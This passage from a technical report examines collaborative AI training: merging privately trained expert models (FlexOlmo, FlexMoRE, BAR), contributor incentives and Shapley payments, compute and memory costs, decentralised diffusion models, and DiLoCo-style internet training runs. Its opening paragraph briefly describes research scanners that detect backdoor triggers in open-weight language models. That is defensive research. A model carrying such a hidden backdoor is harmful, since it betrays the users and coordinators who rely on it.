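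Other detection tools are under development. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner looks for three effects that triggers have on a model's internal behaviour, and Microsoft reports a low rate of false alarms. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Those models were small, and the method could fail when an attacker designed the backdoor to avoid it. Such tools can help a coordinator reject some bad contributions, but they can't yet prove that an unknown contributor's expert is safe.

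### Why would anyone contribute?

The simplest incentive to contribute is getting a better model for one's own purposes. Feng and colleagues asked 30 people outside the project to compare answers from contributors' models with answers from the combined system, without knowing which was which. The evaluators preferred the combined system in 70.8% of 2,250 judgements and the contributor's model in 10.9%. The combined system used many models, so some of its advantage may come from extra compute. Some contributors also lack this incentive, since FlexOlmo's mathematics and code owners would have done better in their own subjects with their own expert models alone.

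If the merged model is public, an organisation can also benefit without contributing anything. Payment could make contributing more attractive, and Feng and colleagues suggest dividing the proceeds by Shapley value, a measure from game theory. A contributor's Shapley value is the average improvement it makes on joining, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join.

Suppose a legal expert alone raises a system's score by 6 points, a medical expert alone raises it by 4, and both together raise it by 8. The legal expert adds 6 points if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 5. The medical expert adds 4 or 2, so its share is 3. If the legal expert's owner submits a second copy under another name, the system gets no better, but the two copies together receive 5.33 points and the medical expert only 2.67. A payment scheme would therefore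 need to detect duplicates and verify who the contributors are.

The calculation also requires much more computation as the group grows. Twenty experts can form about a million combinations, so a real project would have to estimate the shares from a sample of them. The participants would first have to agree on which tests define the score, because different tests would change everyone's payment.

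Someone must also host the merged model, pay for its use and decide who may use it. The seed's licence limits what participants can do with experts built from it, and the merged model must meet the conditions of the seed and every active expert.

Contributors keep some bargaining power if their experts remain separate, because they can set conditions or ask the host to stop using them. But Feng and colleagues assembled and ran their systems themselves, and "participation" in their project meant agreeing to the use of a model the contributor had already released. They leave open who should decide on new contributions, permitted uses and deployment.

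## What does each participant pay, in training and in use?

FlexOlmo is a good example for working out what an organisation's share would cost, because Shi and colleagues published the main quantities. They trained the seed on 1 trillion tokens, using 512 H100 chips for three days, and each expert on another 50 billion tokens. The hours, prices and block sizes below are derived from those figures.

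### The training bill

Training the seed for three days on 512 chips took 36,864 GPU-hours and about 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, so each chip averaged 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its peak speed. An expert trained on a twentieth as many tokens. At the same speed, training a plain copy of the seed on that many tokens would take about 1,840 GPU-hours, or just under ten days on one server with eight H100s.

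Running the frozen anchor beside the expert adds to this, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedforward blocks. The whole model has 37 billion parameters and eight sets of these blocks. When four sets run, 20 billion parameters are active, so the other four sets hold 17 billion, or 4.25 billion each. That leaves about 3 billion for the shared layers.

Training an expert involves running the shared layers and two sets of blocks, 11.5 billion weights in all. For each token, the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight, or 23 billion. The backward pass takes another 23 billion to carry the error signal through the weights, including the frozen ones. Only the 4.25 billion new weights need gradients, which adds 8.5 billion. The total is 54.5 billion FLOP per token, compared with 43.5 billion for a plain copy, so the anchor increases training compute by about 25%. Training one expert takes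 about 2,300 GPU-hours, or twelve days on the eight-chip server.

The prices below use $2 per H100-hour, the rate in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report on a later family of models.

| Item | Tokens | GPU-hours (derived) | Cost (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1,000 billion | 36,900 | $74,000 |
| One expert | 50 billion | 2,300 | $4,600 |
| All seven experts | 350 billion | 16,200 | $32,000 |
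| Optional router tuning | 5 billion | 340 | $700 |
| Whole model | 1,355 billion | 53,400 | $107,000 |

Shi and colleagues report a total of 400 billion tokens for the experts, although seven experts at 50 billion each would make 350 billion. They may be counting another 50 billion for the public blocks. The seed accounts for 71% of all tokens by their total and 74% by the lower one. Its share of the compute is about 69%, because the anchor makes each of the experts' tokens require more compute.

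These costs cover only runs that work the first time. The *Olmo 3* team lost at least a day of a roughly five-day reinforcement learning run to instability. In another stage, testing a full set of learning rates took several days instead of about 18 hours because of cluster problems. Participants also have to pay staff and prepare their data.

### Experts in reasoning can cost much more

The $4,600 pays for training an expert that only predicts text. Morrison and colleagues began training BAR's mathematics and code experts with a similar stage of up to 50 billion tokens on 64 H100s. At FlexOlmo's speed, that stage would take about a day and a half. They then used 16 H100s for finetuning and for reinforcement learning.

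Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate its own training text. Each round in BAR used 64 problems, with eight attempts at each and up to 4,096 tokens per attempt, so the model could generate 2.1 million tokens in one round.

After Olmo 3's first release, Ai2 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at the same rate, nearly fifty times the cost of a FlexOlmo expert. The model's size, 32 billion parameters, explains some, but not most, of the difference. A small group can afford to teach a model new subject matter, but long training in reasoning may be too expensive.

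The coordinator also needs more compute as the number of experts grows. Morrison and colleagues trained BAR's router on 40 H100s, eight for each set of blocks, even though all the other weights stayed frozen.

### Who can afford the seed?

A patient university group could train a seed like FlexOlmo's, since one eight-chip server would finish it in about six months if nothing went wrong. Smaller seeds have become cheaper still. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained on RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards, for less than $5,090. But stronger seeds soon become too expensive:

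| Seed | GPU-hours | Cost | Time on one server with eight of the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Puro-2B* | 22,500 (RTX 5090) | under $5,090 | 4 months |
| FlexOlmo's 7B seed | 36,900 (H100) | $74,000 | 6 months |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1.4 million (H100) | $2.75 million | nearly 20 years |

The Olmo 3 figure covers 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s and includes post-training. Pretraining alone, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 980,000 GPU-hours.

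Experts built on such a seed would still be fairly cheap. Training one on 50 billion tokens at the same speed would take 8,900 GPU-hours, or about 11,000 if the anchor again added a quarter to the time. The higher figure comes to $22,000, or two months on one server. Seven such experts would account for 6% of all the training tokens, compared with 26% in FlexOlmo. When Shi and colleagues applied their method to a seed trained on 4 trillion tokens, the two new experts accounted for 2.4%.

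Separate training therefore lets participants without a large cluster train experts, but someone with a large cluster still has to supply a strong seed. A stronger seed leaves participants with a smaller share of the work, and may also leave them with a smaller share of the improvement. Kumaresan found that merging experts from a fully trained 1B seed brought almost no gain.

### Free seeds are a subsidy

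If FlexOlmo's seven owners had split the cost of their seed model equally, each would have paid about $10,500, more than twice the cost of its own expert. A seventh of the cost of Olmo 3 Think 32B would be about $390,000. Participants who start from a released model avoid this cost because someone else has already paid it.

In FlexOlmo's case this was Ai2, which depends on donations and grants, so its support is not guaranteed. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive and one of FlexOlmo's researchers, left in March 2026. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies at the largest scale was the best use of philanthropic money. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, Microsoft then recruited Farhadi and several colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who also worked on FlexOlmo.

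In November 2026, Ai2 published Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 provides copies saved throughout training, so researchers can continue training from any of them. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents the models as a way to study how language models learn on modest compute. Small projects could start from them, but they are much smaller than the 7B models used in FlexOlmo and BAR.

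If a developer stopped releasing seeds, participants could keep using the ones they had already downloaded, subject to the licence. But their merged model would gradually fall behind, because new experts can't easily make up for an outdated seed. A new seed is useful, but every owner has to train its expert again to use it, which would cost FlexOlmo's owners another $4,600 each.

The developer could also attach stricter terms to the new version, such as a ban on commercial use. The participants would then have to agree on whether to accept those terms or keep the old seed.

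The seed's final weights alone may also not be enough. FlexOlmo's router tuning needs the seed's public training data, and BAR needs the weights from before post-training and the original finetuning examples. Ai2 notes that researchers often have access only to a model's final weights. It released more than that for Olmo 3, and *Olmo 3* describes a "model flow" that can be traced back to the training data. A group choosing a seed therefore has reason to check which materials come with it, as well as how well it scores.

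### Memory grows with every contributor

At 16 bits per weight, FlexOlmo's 37 billion parameters take up 74 GB, compared with about 14 GB for its seed model. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so the merged model just fits on one chip, with little room left for the text it processes. One more expert would add 8.5 GB and require a second chip, unless the host compressed the weights.

The host needs this memory even though only half of the blocks run for each token. The router chooses again for every token in every layer, so any block may have to run at any moment. If the host kept idle blocks on disk, the model would constantly have to wait for them to load.

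Compute grows differently. FlexOlmo uses four sets of blocks per token however many there are, so another expert adds memory but almost no computation. BAR works best when all its sets run, and KALAVAI runs every expert as a complete model. These estimates assume that all three designs use experts the size of FlexOlmo's:

| Design | Memory, 7 experts | Memory, 20 experts | Compute per token, 7 experts | Compute per token, 20 experts |
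|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate blocks, four sets active | 74 GB | 185 GB | 2.8 × seed | 2.8 × seed |
| Separate blocks, all sets active | 74 GB | 185 GB | 5.1 × seed | 12.7 × seed |
| Complete models, all active | 102 GB | 290 GB | 7 × seed | 20 × seed |

The top row may be optimistic for 20 experts. Shi and colleagues found that activating four of eight sets was enough on one benchmark, but a larger and more varied collection might need more active ones.

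Kumaresan measured the time and memory needed to run complete models on an RTX 5090. Three merged 410M experts took 2.86 times as long as the seed to process a text, and three 1B experts took 3.35 times as long. Memory use tripled with the smaller experts and grew 3.6-fold with the larger ones.

Since KALAVAI's router gave nearly all the weight to one expert, Kumaresan also tried running only that expert. With the 410M models, this restored the seed's speed but raised the loss from 2.568 to 3.106, worse than the seed's 2.692. Kumaresan suggests that the router and the final output both depend on signals from the other experts. This is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, in which running only the matching expert for each domain's text gave the same loss as running all three. The poor result may therefore come from how the faster version was built. If so, a better version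 could save most of the extra compute, but little memory, because all the experts must still be loaded.

Other methods can reduce the compute or memory needed to run the model. Morrison and colleagues suggest splitting each expert into smaller pieces so that the router can activate fewer weights at a time, and *FlexMoRE* (2026) uses low-rank experts to cut the number of parameters by 67%. A FlexOlmo user can also leave out experts. A newspaper that needs only the anchor and the news expert would load about 23 GB, which fits on one 32 GB RTX 5090. The full model would need three of those cards.

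### When is one larger model the better buy?

The compute used to train FlexOlmo could instead train an ordinary 7B model on about 1.45 trillion tokens, or an ordinary 20B model on about 510 billion. The 20B model would need as much compute per token as FlexOlmo, but only 40 GB of memory. Shi and colleagues didn't train either model, so it's unclear which of the three would score best.

The closest comparisons have mixed results. After the same further training, FlexOlmo scored three points higher than the ordinary OLMo-2 7B. But an ordinary 7B model fully retrained on BAR's domains scored slightly higher than BAR, and it needs less than a third as much compute per token. Quality alone doesn't settle the choice, which also depends heavily on how the data arrives and how much people will use the model.

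Joint training takes less compute if one organisation has all the data at the start. Training a plain 7B model on all seven of FlexOlmo's private datasets, at 50 billion tokens each, would take about 12,900 GPU-hours, compared with 16,200 for the separate experts. But the organisation would also have to find a good mixture of the domains, which Morrison and colleagues describe as a costly process of trial and error.

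If the datasets arrive one at a time, however, and the developer retrains on everything after each arrival, training separate experts would take less compute from the second dataset on. By the seventh, the retraining would have processed 1.4 trillion tokens, more than the seed was trained on, and used about 51,600 GPU-hours.

Heavy use favours the smaller model. FlexOlmo needs about 25 billion more FLOP per token than an ordinary 7B model, so after about 750 billion tokens the extra compute equals what it took to train all seven experts. A group of hospitals that processes 100 million tokens a day would take 20 years to reach that point, but a popular service that processes 10 billion a day would take 75 days. In money, the extra cost of use would probably equal the cost of training after fewer tokens, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training.

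Separate experts are therefore better value when the owners can't pool their data, or when new domains keep arriving and use is fairly light. One jointly trained model is better value for an organisation that holds all the data and expects many users. An owner who needs help with only one subject can spend less than on either by training a plain copy of a free seed for about $3,700 and running it in 14 GB of memory.

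## Have independent groups built models this way?

Hardly any independent groups have built models this way. In most published work, a single team trained all the experts and only simulated separate owners. A few teams have reused a method or a set of experts that another laboratory released. In one project, researchers at many institutions contributed finished models, but they had made them for other purposes. There appears to be no published case in which several organisations agreed on a seed model, trained experts on their own private data and merged the results.

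A single team trained all the experts in each of Branch-Train-Merge, Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo, and Morrison and colleagues trained all of BAR's. A single researcher produced all 20 "contributors" in KALAVAI's largest test. Singha and colleagues adopted FlexOlmo's way of training experts, and Jiang and colleagues compared their own method with FlexOlmo, but both teams also simulated the separate data owners. A Danish project, however, built on experts that another organisation had trained.

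### The Danish project

Danish Foundation Models is a research collaboration that develops open language models for Danish. Its members include the University of Southern Denmark, Aarhus University, the University of Copenhagen, the Alexandra Institute and the company Ordbogen (Lundgreen, 2026, *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models*). A Danish ministry funds the collaboration.

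According to Ai2, the project adopted FlexOlmo because those who would gain most from a Danish model (hospitals, universities, public bodies and smaller companies) often hold data they can't share. Jacob Nielsen, a researcher at Ordbogen and the University of Southern Denmark, told Ai2 that his team imagined national projects training models on their own texts and then combining them. Users could eventually download only the parts for the languages and subjects they need and run them on their own computers.

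FlexOlmo's experts are too large for this, because each one adds 4.33 billion parameters. Researchers at the university and Ordbogen therefore developed *FlexMoRE*, published in February 2026. It keeps the public model's feedforward blocks at full size and replaces the other experts with low-rank adapters.

The team made these adapters from experts that Ai2 had already released. For each weight matrix, it subtracted the public model's weights from the expert's, which leaves the change that training had made:

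Δ = W_expert − W_public

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this change into simple patterns and orders them from largest to smallest. An adapter of rank r keeps only the r largest patterns, so that

W_expert ≈ W_public + B · A,

where B and A are two thin matrices that store those patterns.

A full matrix in FlexOlmo's feedforward blocks measures 4,096 by 11,008 and holds 45 million numbers. An adapter needs 4,096 + 11,008 = 15,104 numbers for each unit of rank, so an adapter of rank 64 needs just under a million, about 2% of the original. Above a rank of about 3,000, the adapter would be larger than the matrix it replaces.

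Ai2 had released six of FlexOlmo's seven experts. The Danish team tested each of them at ranks from 1 to 16,384, doubling the rank each time. For the merged model it considered only ranks up to 2,048, because the higher ones would have increased the number of parameters. Within that limit, it chose the rank at which each expert scored best on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. This gave a rank of 1 for news, 8 for academic papers, 64 for code, 128 for both creative writing and Reddit, and 2,048 for mathematics. With four sets of blocks active, the results were:

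| | Full-size experts | FlexMoRE |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33.3 billion | 10.8 billion |
| Memory at 16 bits (derived) | 67 GB | 22 GB |
| Nine multiple-choice sets | 67.1 | 69.4 |
| Questions with written answers | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 40.1 | 42.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Average of all six groups of tests | 45.5 | 47.2 |

FlexMoRE therefore scored higher with less than a third of the parameters. It would fit on one 32 GB consumer graphics card.

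The gain in quality is less certain than the saving in memory. None of the six groups of tests is dedicated to code, news, poetry or mathematics, and FlexOlmo's experts had helped most with some of these. The news adapter keeps less than 0.1% of its expert's parameters, and the comparison doesn't show whether it still helps with news. Some of the improvement may come from weakening experts that had harmed the model's general abilities. The team also chose the adapters' ranks using one of the six groups of tests in the comparison. When it gave all the adapters the same rank, even the best rank averaged 45.6, almost the same as the full-size experts.

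Compression also reduces performance more on reasoning than on knowledge. Only the mathematics expert had a lower average at every rank up to 2,048, falling from 47.8 to 47.2 at the best of them. The best rank for an expert was typically about 4 on MMLU but about 2,900 on difficult reasoning, and an adapter of that rank saves almost no space. With two sets of blocks active, the full-size model scored 44.7 on difficult reasoning, higher than any version of FlexMoRE in the comparison.

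### Why did these adapters work?

Kumaresan's failed low-rank experts had to learn their domain with only a few adjustable weights, whereas the Danish adapters come from experts that had already learned successfully at full size. Singular value decomposition gives the closest approximation to a matrix at a given rank, measured by squared error, so the adapters keep as much of the learned change as their rank allows.

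Discarding the smaller patterns also moves an expert back towards the public model. This could undo some of the forgetting that comes from training on one kind of text, and it would explain why the Reddit expert's average rose from 42.2 to 45.2 after compression.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The Danish team's design also allows owners to train adapters from the start, but the team didn't try this, so no experiment compares the two routes under the same conditions. For now, the method mainly helps whoever runs the merged model. An owner still has to train a full-size expert before anyone can compress it, so training takes as much compute as before.

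### Have Danish institutions contributed experts?

There is no published evidence that independent groups have built models this way. FlexMoRE, a Danish research project, involved no new training and contains no Danish expert. Ai2 had already trained all six of FlexMoRE's experts and took no part in the project.

According to Lundgreen, the project's researchers trained its strongest model so far centrally, with no separate experts. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe a single model with 1.78 billion parameters, trained from scratch on eight Nvidia B200 chips in just under three weeks. Several of them had also worked on FlexMoRE. An improved version averaged 77.8 on seven English tests, compared with 77.1 for Qwen 3.5 9B, which is about five times its size.

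Outside organisations contributed data to Mimir rather than models. The library-services company DBC and the online encyclopedia Lex.dk supplied texts under agreements that forbid publishing them. The researchers turned these texts into exercises, such as summarising a book review or answering a question from an encyclopedia article, and trained only on the exercises. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues report that two audits found very little memorised text.

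The University of Southern Denmark's *Danish language model project enters a new phase* describes UCloud, a national computing platform where the project can store datasets from libraries and media organisations and work on them directly. The platform gained a new supercomputer in May 2026. Before that, researchers sometimes waited up to five days for a GPU.

A contract and a secure central platform were evidently enough for these two organisations to share their data. Hospitals may not be able to share patient records on any terms, so the original reason for training separate experts remains. But better central computing makes it easier to build a Danish model without separate experts, and each dataset that an owner agrees to share reduces the need for them.

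### Sixty-one models that already existed

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* describes the closest thing to a community-built system. Feng and colleagues asked 236 researchers around the world for language models they had trained in their own work, and received 61 models from 28 institutions. They asked for specialised versions of major open models, such as Llama or Qwen, that had fewer than 10 billion parameters and could follow basic instructions. The University of Washington, where most of the organisers work, supplied the most models.

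The team kept the 32 models that scored best on a set of held-out questions and combined them using 14 existing methods. Four choose which model should answer, or have models take turns writing parts of an answer. Six have the models read, judge or build on one another's answers, and the last four combine the models' weights.

Model Swarms, one of the most successful, works on the models' weights. It scores each model on practice questions. Over up to ten rounds, it moves each model's weights towards the best-scoring weights that model has had so far and the best-scoring weights any model has had. The models must have the same architecture, so the team used its Qwen imitations of the contributed models, each trained on the original model's answers to 12,325 questions.

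Going from 2 models to 32 raised scores by 29% on average. Across five areas, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, the best systems beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by an average of 17%, although Llama has 2.4 times as many parameters as all 32 models combined. The lead was larger on some tests of culture and values. One of these measures whether a model can tell which human values a situation supports or violates. Model Swarms scored 77.3% on it, compared with 53.7% to 56.3% for the large single models. Always giving the most common answer would score 50.5%.

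These comparisons somewhat favour the combined systems. Model Swarms tunes its weights on practice questions from each test's own dataset, and the imitations had trained on questions from the same datasets, while Llama was used as released. Some of the methods also use more compute per question than Llama does, though the team reports that the advantage remained when compute per question was equal. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, as do many of the contributed models.

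One test kept the number of models at eight and varied how different they were. Eight distinct models did 14.5% better than one model copied eight times. Taking one model from each of eight institutions, instead of all eight from the University of Washington, improved the result by 18%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the variety of the contributions, which a single laboratory would find hard to reproduce. The combined systems also solved more than 15% of the problems that every individual model had failed.

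However, combining models doesn't always help. Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the 26 methods in *MoCo*, their software library for combining models, on groups of three models. On average, the methods beat the individual models in 61% of the settings.

The three methods that ranked highest with 32 models all further train the contributed models or imitations of them. An organiser therefore needs enough compute to train many models, and contributors can't assume that the final system will use their model as they submitted it.

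Contributors also didn't have to adopt a common seed, agree on a domain or train anything new, as they would in a planned joint project. That makes it very easy to join, and any of the almost 3 million open models on Hugging Face in August 2026 could be used as a part. But the contributors had already published their weights, so the project doesn't show whether owners of private data would take part. Nobody had designed the models to fill one another's gaps, either.

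Feng and colleagues contrast their work with Marin, an open laboratory where outsiders contribute to one shared training process. Marin's participants plan a model together, but they produce a single model with no separate experts. Volunteers have also trained single models over the internet, regularly exchanging updates during training.

### Image and video models

Researchers have also tested separate training on image generators, most of which are diffusion models. These models learn to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. At each step, an ideal model would predict the average direction from the noisy picture towards all the training pictures it could have come from.

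McAllister, Tancik and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Diffusion Models*, showed that this average can be divided exactly among experts. If the training pictures fall into separate groups, then

u(x) = Σ P(group k | x) × uₖ(x),

where uₖ(x) is the direction predicted by an expert that trained only on group k, and a router estimates the probabilities. If the router thinks a noisy picture is 90% likely to be a landscape and 10% likely to be a portrait, the two experts' predictions count for 0.9 and 0.1. With perfect experts and a perfect router, the result would be the same as from a perfect model trained on everything. The experts don't need a shared seed, and they could even have different architectures, because the system combines only their predictions.

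Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Luma AI used a program to sort pictures into eight groups by visual content. They trained one expert on each group, using the same total compute for the eight experts as for a single model. The usual quality score, FID, measures how far the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the experts together scored 6.08 and the single model scored 8.49.

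Sorting the pictures at random gave clearly worse results, as it had for text in Branch-Train-Merge. The largest version had eight experts with 3 billion parameters each. Training one expert takes the equivalent of six and a half days on a single cloud server.

Jiang, Seraj and colleagues (2025) at the company Bagel Labs applied the method in their paper *Paris* and released the resulting model. They trained eight experts with 605 million parameters each on 11 million images, using about a sixteenth of the compute that McAllister and colleagues used for a comparable model. The quality was also lower, with an FID (lower is better) of 12.45, compared with an estimated 5.5 to 10.5 for the earlier work.

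Bagel Labs also compared a single model with a smaller version of Paris, which had 129 million parameters per expert. Using one expert at each step, Paris scored 30.6, slightly worse than the single model's 29.6 (lower is better). Using two, it scored 22.6 but needed twice the compute for each picture. Using all eight, it scored 47.9, even though the formula calls for all of them. Real experts probably predict badly on pictures unlike those they trained on, so including them can make the result worse.

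### Do the experts have to train in the same way?

In the language projects, all experts learn by predicting the next token. Image experts can learn to predict either the noise in a picture or the direction towards the clean picture. *Heterogeneous Decentralized Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Seraj and colleagues, 2026), also from Bagel Labs, combined experts of both kinds.

They convert a noise prediction into a direction with simple arithmetic. In the simplest case, a noisy picture is a mixture x = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise. If an expert predicts the noise n, then

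estimated picture = (x − t × n) / (1 − t),

and the direction is the estimated picture minus n. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, half of it is noise (t = 0.5), and the expert predicts noise of 0.6. The estimated clean value is (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.4, and the direction is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the pixel should become darker.

The FID was 11.88 when two of the eight experts predicted noise and 12.45 when all eight predicted directions. This improvement is small compared with the effect of the settings used to generate the pictures, which alone moved the mixed version's score from 11.88 to 15.09. Still, the result suggests that image contributors would not have to agree on whether their experts predict noise or directions. Each expert trained on a single GPU with 24 to 48 GB of memory, starting from a released ImageNet model.

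Rouzbayani, Roy and colleagues extended Bagel Labs' work to video in *Paris 2.0* (2026). They trained three experts with 11 billion parameters each, starting from the weights of FLUX.1-dev, an open image model. On 2,048 short, low-resolution clips, the experts scored 279 on Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of FID, while a single model trained with the same data and total compute scored 561.

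| Test | Experts | Separate training | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures (Berkeley and Luma AI) | 8 × 895 million | 6.08 | 8.49 |
| Paris, one expert per step | 8 × 129 million | 30.6 | 29.6 |
| Paris, two experts per step | 8 × 129 million | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| Paris 2.0 video | 3 × 11 billion | 279 | 561 |

Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row. The experts usually beat a single model trained with the same compute, which is encouraging for separate training as a technique. The results are much weaker evidence about independent groups, because in each project one team divided a dataset it already held and trained the router on pictures from every part of it. McAllister and colleagues suggest that owners of private images could have their experts generate artificial pictures for the router to learn from, but they didn't test this.

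### What do the projects have in common?

| Project | Common base | Who trained the experts | Size of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexOlmo | A 7B seed | One team | 37 billion |
| FlexMoRE | The same seed | The FlexOlmo team, before the Danish team compressed them | 10.8 billion |
| Scaling Participation | 11 families of open models | Researchers at 28 institutions | 170 billion across 32 models |
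| Paris | A released image encoder | One company | 4.8 billion |
| Paris 2.0 | FLUX.1-dev | One company | 33 billion |

Each of these projects depends on something its participants shared before they began working separately. Even the 61 contributed models derive from a few open models, and the methods that combined their weights needed a single Qwen model as a common form. In Paris, all the experts work on compressed images from the same released encoder.

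A small team also organised each project, chose how to combine the parts and ran the tests. The 28 institutions contributed models but didn't help make these decisions. The parts were fairly small too. The contributed language models averaged 5.3 billion parameters, and the video experts, which were the largest, had 11 billion.

No separate owners of private data are on the list, and the price of computing probably isn't the reason. An expert like FlexOlmo's costs about $4,600 in computing, which most hospitals and ministries could afford. They would also need staff who can train one, legal permission to share its weights, and a reason to expect that the merged model will serve them better than an expert of their own. In August 2025, Ai2 was looking for its first partners with sensitive data. When it described the Danish work in July 2026, it named no organisation that had contributed an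 expert trained on such data.

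## Why do the largest collaborative runs still exchange updates?

Strangers have already trained a large language model together over the internet. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant AI released in March 2026. They all worked on one model and exchanged updates throughout the run, rather than training separate experts and merging them.

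Exchanging updates lets participants put all their computing power into a single model and train it from random weights, without needing a seed.

### Training apart for a few hundred steps

Most of these runs use DiLoCo, a method from 2023, or one of its successors. Each node, meaning one participant's machine or cluster, holds a full copy of the model. It trains this copy on its own share of the data for H ordinary steps, the inner steps. All the nodes then take one outer step together. Each node r calculates how far its weights θᵣ have moved from the shared starting weights θ, and the R nodes average these changes:

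Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ₁ + … + Δ_R) / R

The number α sets the size of the outer step. If α is 1, the new shared weights are the average of the nodes' weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of the earlier outer steps into the next one. The method therefore resembles merging experts by averaging their weights, except that the nodes average repeatedly, before their copies can drift far apart.

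Epoch AI reports that nodes can take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. For a model like FlexOlmo's seed, exchanging every 500 steps would cut the number of uploads from 250,000 to 500. At 60 megabits per second, the uploads would take eleven days instead of almost fifteen years.

The loss in quality grows with the number of nodes. Epoch AI estimates from published experiments that going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as cutting the training compute 1.5-fold. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one, since 10,000 ≈ 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and the runs described below never combined more than about 20 full copies at once.

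### How much traffic can compression save?

Nodes can also send less data in each exchange. These savings are relative to sending 32-bit numbers at every step:

| Technique | Reduction in traffic |
|---|---|
| Exchanging updates every 500 steps | 500-fold |
| 8-bit numbers, as in INTELLECT-1 | 4-fold |
| 4-bit numbers, as in Streaming DiLoCo | 8-fold |
| Only the largest changes, at 2 bits each, as in Covenant-72B | 146-fold |
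| Compressed signals between the parts of a split model | 64- to 100-fold |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how that run reached 146-fold compression. The software divided the weight changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072. Participants also exchanged updates only every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

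Discarding 63 of every 64 changes would normally lose a lot of information. Each participant therefore kept the unsent changes, scaled them to 95% of their value and added them to the next round's changes, a technique called error feedback. Suppose a weight changes by 0.4 in every round, and a change must reach 1 to be among the largest in its block. The running total is 0.4 after one round, 0.78 after two and 1.14 after three, so the participant sends it in the third round.

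Other methods change what the nodes send, or when. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes sending only the sign of each selected number, which made already compressed updates more than three times smaller. Streaming DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times, while the nodes continue training. Epoch AI estimates that this could have eliminated much of the time INTELLECT-1 spent waiting for communication and allowed a model about twice as large.

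Nodes may not need to have identical weights after every round either. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), each node sends a small selection of its weights to a few partners, which change from round to round. With 16 nodes, sending 6.25% of the weights to each of two partners takes an eighth of a model's worth of data per node, compared with 1.875 models' worth for the usual method of averaging all the weights. *SPICE* also kept most of its training speed when some links temporarily slowed down. But the main quality tests used a model with only 134 million parameters, so the method's value for large runs is unproven.

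### Splitting one model across many machines

Every DiLoCo node needs enough memory to train the whole model. Cruz argues in *Orion-100B* that the smallest participant's memory therefore limits the model's size. He also notes that any one node could in principle train the model alone, so the others only make training faster. His company, Macrocosmos, builds a system that avoids the memory limit through pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine only some of the layers.

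A machine in a pipeline runs the text through its own layers and sends the results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. Gradients travel back through the machines in reverse order. The machines have to communicate within every training step, so they can't work alone for hundreds of steps.

Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, considers a 7.5-billion-parameter model processing one text of about 4,000 tokens. The activations after one layer come to 67 MB, which takes about five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. With 32 layers on 32 machines, one forward pass would take around three minutes. The company Pluralis designed a model whose activations can be rebuilt from about a hundredth as many numbers, which cuts each transfer to 0.05 seconds. It trained its 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model this way and reports results similar to an ordinary transformer's.

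Larger models suit this arrangement better. Doubling a model's width roughly doubles the activations but quadruples the computation, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

Pluralis also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with volunteers, who contributed more than 1,700 consumer GPUs during the run. Several volunteers held copies of the same layers and averaged their gradients, but some dropped out during the averaging. At times, a machine averaged with only 10% of its partners. Retrying would have taken too long, so the system let the copies drift apart and averaged a small part of their weights after every fifth update to bring them closer again.

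### How good are the models?

INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in 2024, was the first of the larger DiLoCo runs. Its nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised, which took 7 minutes according to Epoch AI and 8.3 minutes according to Lidin and colleagues. Nous Research trained Consilience 40B with its own compression method. Both projects accepted only approved participants, whereas anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant-72B.

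Lidin and colleagues tested all three models in the same way, without giving them worked examples. They included three models that other developers had trained in data centres:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training | MMLU | Average of seven tests (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, up to 14 nodes | 32.7 | 57.7 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2 | 49.0 |
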